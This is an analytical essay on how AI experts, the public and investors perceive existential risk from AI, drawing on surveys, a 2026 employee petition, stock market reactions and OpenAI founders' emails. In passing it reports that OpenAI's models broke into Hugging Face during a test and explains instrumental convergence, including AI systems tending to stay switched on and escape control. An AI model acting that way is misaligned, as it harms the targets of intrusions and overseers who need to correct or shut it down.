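Research by the psychologist Paul Slovic did much to establish the idea that experts are calmer about risk. In the late 1970s, he and his colleagues asked several groups to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth.

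The professionals' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. Other people also cared about whether they had chosen to face the hazard, whether anyone could control it, how new it was and whether it could kill many people at once. Slovic therefore did not conclude that the public was simply ignorant. The professionals also sometimes saw more danger than the public did, ranking X-rays seventh while the League's members ranked them 22nd.

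Misaligned AI has nearly every quality that worried Slovic's lay respondents, so by his account we would expect the public to fear it whatever the true risk. Mortality figures reassured the professionals about nuclear power, but AI researchers have no such record for superintelligence, and Gold objected to their estimates for that reason.

Later researchers doubted that the contrast between experts and the public was so strong. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright found only nine studies comparing the two, and little evidence in them that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. In the more recent studies, the experts also differed from the public in social traits that affect how people judge risk, which is the composition effect again. In 2002, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg called the standard account of experts'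 risk perception an "urban legend". He pointed out that it rested largely on those fifteen professionals, who could not have been experts on all 30 hazards.

### What AI experts know about safety

Sjöberg's complaint applies to AI too, because an expert on building AI may not be an expert on how it could go wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured the two kinds of expertise separately. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Most were academics, and the rest were mainly industry engineers and a few safety researchers, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety.

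The respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The respondents then said how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

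Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The respondents who knew least about the safety concepts were also the least concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of everyone else.

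Field concludes that unfamiliarity and low concern are strongly linked, but the link in the data is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The 15% is about four people. The safety researchers could also account for much of the link, since they know the vocabulary and are far more worried than anyone else in the sample.

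| Average agreement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

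The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Industry respondents were slightly more dismissive of catastrophe than academics, as the stake explanation predicts, but the gap is small and there seem to have been only 14 industry respondents.

Safety researchers were more likely than the other experts to think that existing methods could produce AGI, and much less likely to think AGI was too far away to worry about. In the sample as a whole, 42% thought it was too far away to worry about and only 27% thought existing methods could get there. Many of the calm experts were therefore calm because they doubted that AI would be very powerful, a claim Karnofsky thought people absorbed easily. This does little to explain why investors and founders press on, since they believe that claim more firmly than anybody. Experts who dismissed the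 danger because AGI was decades away would also have to reconsider as it came to look closer, even without reading anything about AI safety.

Knowledge of ordinary machine learning was, if anything, associated with less concern. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with it than the rest, and the safety researchers scored lower on its harder concepts. This fits the idea that technical knowledge reassures people, but specialization could also explain it, since people who focus on one subject usually know less about others.

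### Whether study causes concern

Field suggests that experts doubt the dangers largely because they have not encountered the arguments. But worrying about AI could just as plausibly lead people to read the arguments. Few people outside AI safety use the term "instrumental convergence", so knowing it may show only that a person has spent time with people who are worried. The Cambridge fellows in Field's sample had presumably applied for a safety fellowship because they already cared about the subject.

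To test whether reading about AI risk changes minds, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages. One was by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, explaining the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. Another, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, told a vivid story about the near future. The comparison passage was a news article on AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents' views barely changed, whichever passage they read. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

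A longer exposure had more effect on a different audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered surveys both before and after the event (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

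The audience was already worried when it arrived, with the median respondent putting the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, if companies went largely unimpeded, in the 40–60% range. Afterwards, the median answer was in the 60–80% range. This shift overstates the change because the answer ranges were wide. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

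| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' views changed most, as we would expect if the arguments raise concern mainly when people first hear them. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried, which is too few to suggest that experts found the talk unconvincing.

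Attendees who had read a great deal arrived with estimates no higher than the newcomers', although theirs should have been higher if study caused lasting concern. Self-selection may explain this. People who know little about AI risk would probably attend a talk with that title only if they were already uneasy, whereas the well-read might come out of professional interest. The two groups would then give similar estimates even if study does raise concern among people in general.

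The before-and-after comparison also has problems. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may include some who left unimpressed. Respondents had just spent an hour with a speaker who expects everyone to die, and some may have felt that a higher answer was more polite, though the survey was anonymous. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote the study, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The event shows that the arguments can raise a willing listener's estimate in the short term. Field's experiment suggests that a short text affects people who work in AI much less, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

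### What thousands of researchers thought

The best-known figures on researchers' views are now three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

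The respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though most wanted research on reducing the risks to get higher priority. A typical researcher in 2023 took the chance of a catastrophe seriously without necessarily wanting a slowdown. In the worked example, a 5% risk falls between the citizen's threshold for stopping and the investor's.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, makes a good case in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that worried researchers did not push up the figure by answering more often. The invitation went to around 20,000 people and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of them took part, and almost everyone who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This counts against Field's idea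 that unfamiliarity keeps researchers calm, at least for the median respondent. Those who had studied the subject closely could still have given more of the very high estimates.

The critics object to the questions more than the sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many came from the perspective of people who already believe in AI doom. Asking about extinction may well prompt people to take it more seriously. But refusals like his probably did not change the result much. AI Impacts inferred from a small informal poll that about one in ten non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. If they all put the risk at zero and the other non-respondents resembled those who replied, the share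 of researchers who put the risk at 5% or more would fall from about half to about 46%.

Newer figures for the whole field are hard to find. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey in 2025 that was about 50% larger than the 2023 one, but only 4% of the people they contacted replied. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 survey to compare researchers' estimates with those of 241 AI models.

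Individual researchers have since given estimates much higher than 5%. Besides Hubinger's, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. These figures are not comparable, since Irving gave no time limit in the interview and Williams assumed there would be no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Alarmed researchers, such as Coxon and Hubinger, are also more likely to make the news.

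### The statement that AI employees signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that preceded the September warnings. The signers first say that AI could help create a much better future, then warn that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

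Headlines about a call for a slowdown overstate what the signers asked for. They wanted the means to slow down later, not for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The official in the worked example was in the same position.

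The statement had 1,134 signers at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Google's head of AI safety, and Amodei and several of his co-founders.

If every signer had been among the roughly 20,000 authors AI Impacts contacted in 2023, signers would have made up under 7% of that group. The comparison is rough, because the statement was for employees of AI companies, many of whom do not publish, while most academics could not sign. Signers must make up a higher share of the companies' own AI staff, but that share can't be calculated from the signatures alone. Total headcount is a poor denominator, because most of the well over 100,000 people at Google and Meta have no role in training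 advanced models. A missing signature is also hard to interpret, since a researcher may have found the statement too alarmist or too weak.

The signers were among the best informed people in the world about advanced AI, and most of them had a financial stake in it. Their signing is evidence that neither technical knowledge nor money reliably makes people calm about the technology. Signing was easy, however, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were not defying their employers. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

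The personal comments that some signers added are better evidence of what they believed, though those who felt most strongly were probably the most likely to comment. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer, wrote that even after he had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do, "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. In these two cases, technical knowledge seems to have added to the alarm by making the speed of progress harder to ignore.

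Scientists outside the companies organised a separate appeal for a global body to oversee AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, joined 400 scientists in making the appeal in October, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

### Using AI and worrying about it

Most of the public will never read a paper on AI safety, but more people use AI every month. In the United States, opinion of AI has worsened as use has spread, the opposite of what we might expect if familiarity reassured people. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of adults who had used AI to research something rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

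Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Seven in ten Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, though this only returned it to its 2023 level. But among adults under 30, that share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47%, and their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen sharply. Young adults are also the heaviest users. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, more than any older generation.

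Yet individual users are much more hopeful than non-users. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found in November 2025 that 66% of people who used AI every day in their personal lives expected it to make society better over the next 20 years, compared with 19% of those who never used it. Education doesn't seem to explain the gap. Graduates were far more likely to use AI than people who had not gone beyond high school (78% against 50%), but about as likely to think it would make society worse (54% against 52%).

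Rising use and worsening opinion of AI are compatible with users being more hopeful than non-users. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of people who had never used AI fell by only six points. NORC found a 47-point gap in hopefulness between daily users and non-users. Even if every new user had become that much more hopeful, overall opinion would have improved by less than three points. Something else could easily have outweighed that. Fear for jobs is an obvious candidate, since the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between the two polls. Using AI may therefore reassure people somewhat, even as the news alarms users and non-users alike.

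Using AI may also reassure nobody, and hopeful people may simply be quicker to try it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but its surveys can't show how much of the gap comes from each effect, or whether daily users feel any safer about extinction. A person who finds a chatbot helpful has learned something about AI's potential benefits, but very little about whether a far more capable system would obey its makers.

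People who say they know a lot about AI differ from those who only use it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Age probably doesn't explain this gap, because younger people claimed more knowledge but were no more likely to be very concerned. However, respondents rated their own knowledge, and Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link between knowledge and a preference for safety when they used a factual quiz.

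The most knowledgeable group was also more excited than the least knowledgeable (44% against 12%) and less likely to expect more harm than good in daily life. The two groups differed most when asked whether the people leading AI development represented their interests. Of those who knew a great deal, 64% said no, compared with 29% of those who knew hardly anything, most of whom (69%) said they didn't know enough to answer.

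## Investors and the September 2026 warnings

Investors heard two different messages within a week in September 2026. On 8 and 9 September, Coxon and Hubinger warned that AI might kill everyone. On 12 September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and other company leaders backed him. If financial stakes determine how people hear AGI warnings, investors should have ignored the extinction warnings and worried about the slowdown, because only the slowdown threatened the value of their investments.

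### The extinction warning

When Axios asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, he answered "No." He said the question of whether a company might end civilisation did not come up in his meetings (Peck, 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 10 September). Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said investors were looking at revenue, given how fast the AI companies had grown.

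Singh also thought the danger might help those companies. If AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he said of the attention its warnings were getting, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow."

In Karnofsky's story, the listener hears that AI will be powerful but misses that it will be dangerous. Singh's investor has heard both and treats the danger as a source of demand. This makes sense for dangers that customers can pay to be protected from, such as hacking. It makes much less sense for a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control, because customers would be buying more of the thing that threatens them.

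Two investors in the same article were less comfortable, for reasons other than fear of extinction. Paul Kedrosky said investors were "all over the map". Some worried that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a share of the companies, leaving existing shareholders with less. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, found it telling that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the odds of disaster. But he was far more worried about an operational or security failure, like the flawed software update that once wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's value.

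All four considered how the danger could affect a company's accounts while the company still existed. The stake explanation predicts this, and so does the role explanation, at least for Sarma and Singh, whose job is to assess companies' finances. An analyst who owned no AI shares would probably have given the same answers. Four people chosen by a reporter are also a weak sample of Wall Street.

### The call for a slowdown

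Monday 14 September was the first trading day after Amodei's essay. The prices below come from Roytburg, who wrote that morning, and from two reports on the close, Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) and APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026).

| Shares | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | down almost 6% | Late morning |
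| Intel, AMD, Marvell (chips) | down 5% to 6% | Late morning |
| Amazon | down about 1.6% | Late morning |
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | up 1.4% to almost 2% | Late morning |
| Nvidia | down 3.4% | Close |
| ARM, Marvell, Applied Materials (chips and chip equipment) | down 7.1% to 9.7% | Close |
| SoftBank (a major OpenAI investor) | down 10.7% | Close, Tokyo |
| Intuit, Adobe, Autodesk (software) | up 5.3% to 7.8% | Close |
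| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto, Okta (cybersecurity) | up 12% to 14% | Close |

The Nasdaq composite, an index with many technology companies, was down 1.3% early in the day and closed down 0.6%. AMD recovered slightly to a loss of 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), while Marvell fell further. Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, since Xinhua reported that their sector, communication services, closed up 2.79%.

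Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that some AI companies could gain from a slowdown because they could spend less on data centres. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already have, so their profits could keep rising while their spending falls. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which sharply improved its cash flow.

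Bank of America expected the five biggest builders to spend about $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). Much of that money goes to chip companies. Amazon is one of the big builders, so its fall does not fit Luria's account, though it also runs a delivery business that suffers when fuel prices rise.

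Dan Ives, a technology analyst, expected Meta and the software companies to gain for another reason. He thought they could use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, in which case they would keep buying chips. Luria's account therefore fits the fall in chip shares better, although he doubted that a slowdown was coming. He said the companies would not be slowing down until they stopped training models, which they had not done.

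Other professionals were also waiting for evidence. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services told Reuters that he would worry when companies cancelled orders or construction deals. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a significant new risk for chip companies, but he did not expect a major slowdown, because the leading AI companies had only recently committed to large new investments. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth thought that a credible safety framework could make long-term AI spending easier to finance. He worried most that regulators would overreact.

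Investors also had other concerns besides safety that Monday. Brent crude oil came close to $110 a barrel before settling at $105.68. The yield on 10-year US government bonds, which affects borrowing costs across the economy, briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. These pressures tend to push share prices down, so they could explain much of the fall in the overall market. They don't explain as well why Alphabet rose while Nvidia fell, though higher borrowing costs may have contributed to that too, because they hurt companies that borrow to build data centres, and chipmakers sell to those companies. SoftBank also had a separate problem, because Altman had just said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares, which delayed a large payout to its early investors.

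Chip shares recovered after the warnings, which suggests that investors did not really expect a slowdown. The semiconductor index was still up nearly 60% for the year after its losses on Monday 14 September. By 6 October it had reached 13,217.82, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026), about 17% above its 14 September level and about 87% above where it began the year.

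The index then fell by 15.7% in eight trading days, far more than it had lost on 14 September. During the slide, Hock Tan, head of the chipmaker Broadcom, warned that a shortage of capital could hold back AI construction more than a shortage of chips or electricity, and compared many AI investors to casino gamblers. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026) attributed the losses on 12 October to his remarks, which were not about safety. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) reported that the index closed at 9,626.80 on 2 December, still up 35.9% for the year.

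Investors seem to have reacted more to the call for a slowdown than to the talk of extinction, as the stake explanation predicts. But the evidence for their reaction to the extinction talk comes from comments, while the evidence for their reaction to the slowdown call comes mostly from prices. Prices also show who would gain or lose money from a slowdown, not who wants one. Even an investor who had hoped for a slowdown would have had a reason to sell Nvidia shares on hearing that one might be coming.

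### Jensen Huang's case against slowing

Few people have more to lose from a slowdown than Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, before the September warnings, he called predictions of human extinction "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He said the greater danger was scaring workers and companies away from using AI, and suggested that some companies talked about safety to get regulations that would favour them.

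On 15 September, Huang and Amodei both spoke at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. Huang said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. The Chinese business site Huxiu explained his reasoning in *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026). Huang treats safety as an engineering problem. He argues that a company that doubts its product should hold it back and fix it, but that others need not stop. If a company sells a faulty product, customers can leave and existing product liability law can punish it. He also sees no upper limit to investment in computing infrastructure, much of which would be spent on Nvidia's chips.

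Three days later CBS News broadcast part of an interview in which Huang said that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", though he added that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He put the chance that the world would end by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, sees this as a hardening of his position, since he had earlier said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. The two remarks are easier to reconcile than Dina suggests, because Huang accepts that a company may need to slow down over its own problems but rejects an industry-wide slowdown.

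Huang's argument works for a self-driving car or a medical device, where the danger begins when customers start using it, but not for a system that can do damage while its makers are still testing it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so holding back the release would not have prevented the break-in. Product liability would not help with human extinction either, because nobody would be left to sue. Huang's reliance on the courts is more reasonable for losses that victims can survive, such as the hacking of a company.

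Money could easily have influenced Huang's view of AI, but that is hard to show. In 2023, when Nvidia was worth a fraction of its present value, he told the *New Yorker* that AI was no different from how microwaves work. His opinion has not changed much as his stake has grown, but this is only slight evidence that money didn't influence him, because he was already running a company that sold AI chips in 2023.

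The stake explanation only partly fits the positions of other technology leaders. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed more outside testing and Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised Amodei's essay. Shares in Microsoft and in Google's parent company rose on the Monday morning. Huang opposed a slowdown, and his company's shares fell. But Musk also backed Amodei, and shares in his rocket company, SpaceX, which gets some of its business from AI, fell 2%.

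### Why extinction is hard to price

Even an investor who fully believed the warnings would have little reason to sell, so investors' lack of interest in extinction does not necessarily mean they disbelieve the warnings.

Two investors who disagree only about the risk of human extinction will buy the same things, because extinction would end the payments from every investment. Suppose that an AI share will pay $200 in ten years and a government bond will pay $120, provided humanity survives. An investor who puts the risk of extinction at zero compares $200 with $120. An investor who accepts Hubinger's 10% multiplies both payments by 0.9 and compares $180 with $108. In both cases, the share's expected payment is five-thirds of the bond's.

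Peck says existential risk is hard to hedge, and betting against AI shares doesn't solve the problem. Investors who do so make money if prices fall while there is still a market in which to collect, so they are betting that other investors will become more frightened or that the companies will do badly for ordinary reasons.

Selling would not make anybody safer either. As with the rival in the worked example, the danger stays almost exactly the same whatever one shareholder does, so only profit matters to the decision, even for an investor who regards extinction as enormously bad. Such a person could keep every Nvidia share and vote for a candidate who promised to slow AI down. People's decisions about their shares are therefore weak evidence of which policy they want.

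Interest rates might be more informative. Somebody who expects the world to end soon has less reason to save, and a lender who might never be repaid should ask for more interest. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that most investors did not expect transformative AI soon. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, so if lenders generally came to believe Hubinger, interest rates should rise by about one percentage point.

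The 10-year yield did rise by that much in 2026, from 3.97% in February to 4.98% on 14 September, but war in the Middle East, inflation and government debt are enough to explain the increase. After the warnings, the yield went from 4.96% on 11 September to about 5.24% on 9 October, while oil was expensive and investors expected borrowing costs to rise. Lenders evidently did not adopt Hubinger's estimate all at once. But many of them are pension funds and insurers that have to buy bonds whatever their managers think about AI, so this is not good evidence that individual investors disbelieve the warnings.

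Investors can price disasters small enough to leave customers who need protection. On 14 September, after Amodei had warned that AI agents could soon do enormous damage online, cybersecurity shares rose by 12% or more. Singh had argued four days earlier that danger would force people to spend. Investors seem to have agreed, though they expected the money to go to security companies.

### Aschenbrenner's essays and his fund

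Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote one of the passages in Field's experiment, built an investment business on a warning about AGI. He had worked on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI, which dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that superintelligence could follow soon after. He wrote at length about the danger of losing control of such systems. He also argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, so the essays combined the caution frame with the competition frame.

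He then started an investment fund with the same name as the essays. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. In the essays he had urged governments to prepare for an emergency, but a reader who believed his forecast could also use it to choose shares.

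Aschenbrenner's case complicates the stake explanation, because he seems to have first expected AI to become extremely powerful and then invested on that belief. The order is not entirely clear, since he was already talking about an investment firm when his essays came out, and they were good advertising for it. The prize explanation fits him at least as well. Unlike most readers of the essays, he had a gain to look forward to and a way to get it. Now that he has the fund, he also has a stake, which gives him a reason to resist evidence that would lower his forecast.

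### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Aschenbrenner's readers could decide for themselves whether he was warning them or selling to them. Critics of the AI companies say that the companies' leaders are mostly selling. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes a careful version of this charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, and he does not say that the fears are false. If AI can end civilisation, he jokes, it "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

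Other critics are blunter. The investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, said that warnings of danger create hype before share sales and that a slowdown could hide that the companies' growth was already slowing. Huang told CBS that the leaders issuing warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Timnit Gebru, who once helped to lead Google's AI ethics team, thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as autonomous weapons. Each critic suspects a different motive, so evidence against one charge may not refute the others.

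Singh's remark about the roadshow supports the charge that danger attracts investors. SoftBank's fall suggests that a call to slow down does not attract them, at least if they already own part of OpenAI. Serazio's own research also seems to weaken the charge. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs, so the companies evidently prefer to promise customers an easier working day. A defender of the charge could answer that the warnings are meant for investors rather than customers.

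If talk of extinction were good for business, we would expect the largest technology companies to use it too, but most of their leaders have played down the risk. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described fear of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid, and two years later Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped. Those companies already had plenty of customers and capital, though, and a young company that needs to raise billions might judge differently.

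Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online companion to their book. They point out that they and other researchers were warning against building smarter-than-human AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, when they had no company to promote. They say they told Altman and Musk before the founding of OpenAI that the idea seemed foolish, and that they advised Amodei against scaling up AI systems. They also argue that executives' motives have no bearing on how a superintelligence would behave, so whether warnings are profitable doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

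The history shows that AI companies did not invent the warning to sell shares. Executives who repeat it today may still have selfish reasons, even if the warning is true. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a book to sell, and Soares runs an institute devoted to the subject, but they are asking governments to ban the technology, which would be unlikely to raise AI companies' share prices.

Better evidence would come from cases in which a sincere warning and a sales pitch would lead to different behaviour. OpenAI's delayed share sale may become one. If Altman delayed it for safety reasons, OpenAI can be expected to wait until it meets the safety standards he thinks it falls short of. If he delayed it because growth was weak, as Burry's argument implies, OpenAI can be expected to sell shares as soon as its revenue improves, whether or not safety has.

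An executive selling AI would stress the danger when talking to investors and play it down to anybody who might regulate him. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that he left extinction out when he listed his areas of concern for Congress in 2023. This looks more like avoiding trouble than using doom to attract money, though it hardly shows that he was candid.

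Securities filings are useful evidence because a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe the important risks in its business, and buyers can sue if it leaves one out. Anthropic made a securities filing in October 2026. Lawyers like to list every conceivable hazard, so a paragraph about catastrophe in such a filing would be weak evidence of sincerity. A company that talked about extinction in interviews but left it out of the filing would look much worse. Buyers can learn something more definite from Anthropic's legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anyone who buys its shares accepts that the directors could lawfully slow the company down at shareholders' expense.

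The wording of a warning can also help show whether it is marketing. An advertisement would present the danger as serious and the seller as well placed to deal with it, giving customers and governments a reason to choose that company. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is hard to read as an attempt to win over buyers.

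## Founders who believed the warnings and built AI anyway

OpenAI's founders had little money invested in AI when they started it in 2015, so financial interest can't easily explain why they did it. They also knew about the danger. According to a reader's comment in *OpenAI Email Archives*, an online collection of the founders' correspondence, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. They concluded that they ought to build AGI themselves. If elites hear opportunity because they are confident in their own control, we would expect some of them to believe the warnings and build AI anyway.

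### What the founders wrote to one another

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. The emails became public during Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

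Altman gave no reason to think that he and Musk would be more careful than Google, and Musk doesn't seem to have needed one. Musk has since said he backed OpenAI because he thought Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, the lab Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

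The founders' confidence in themselves shows in their plans for running the laboratory. In June 2015 Altman proposed a board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious.

Altman worried about incentives and wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be unconnected to what they built. In November, in an email that OpenAI later published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. He was in less of a hurry about outside rules, and suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way to release a letter he was planning on AI regulation. Musk answered, "Agree on all," in an exchange reproduced in Tech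 Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that they warned Altman and Musk beforehand, the founders had also heard the case against building AI from two of the people who believed it most strongly. But both are committed opponents of the AI companies, and they were writing years later.

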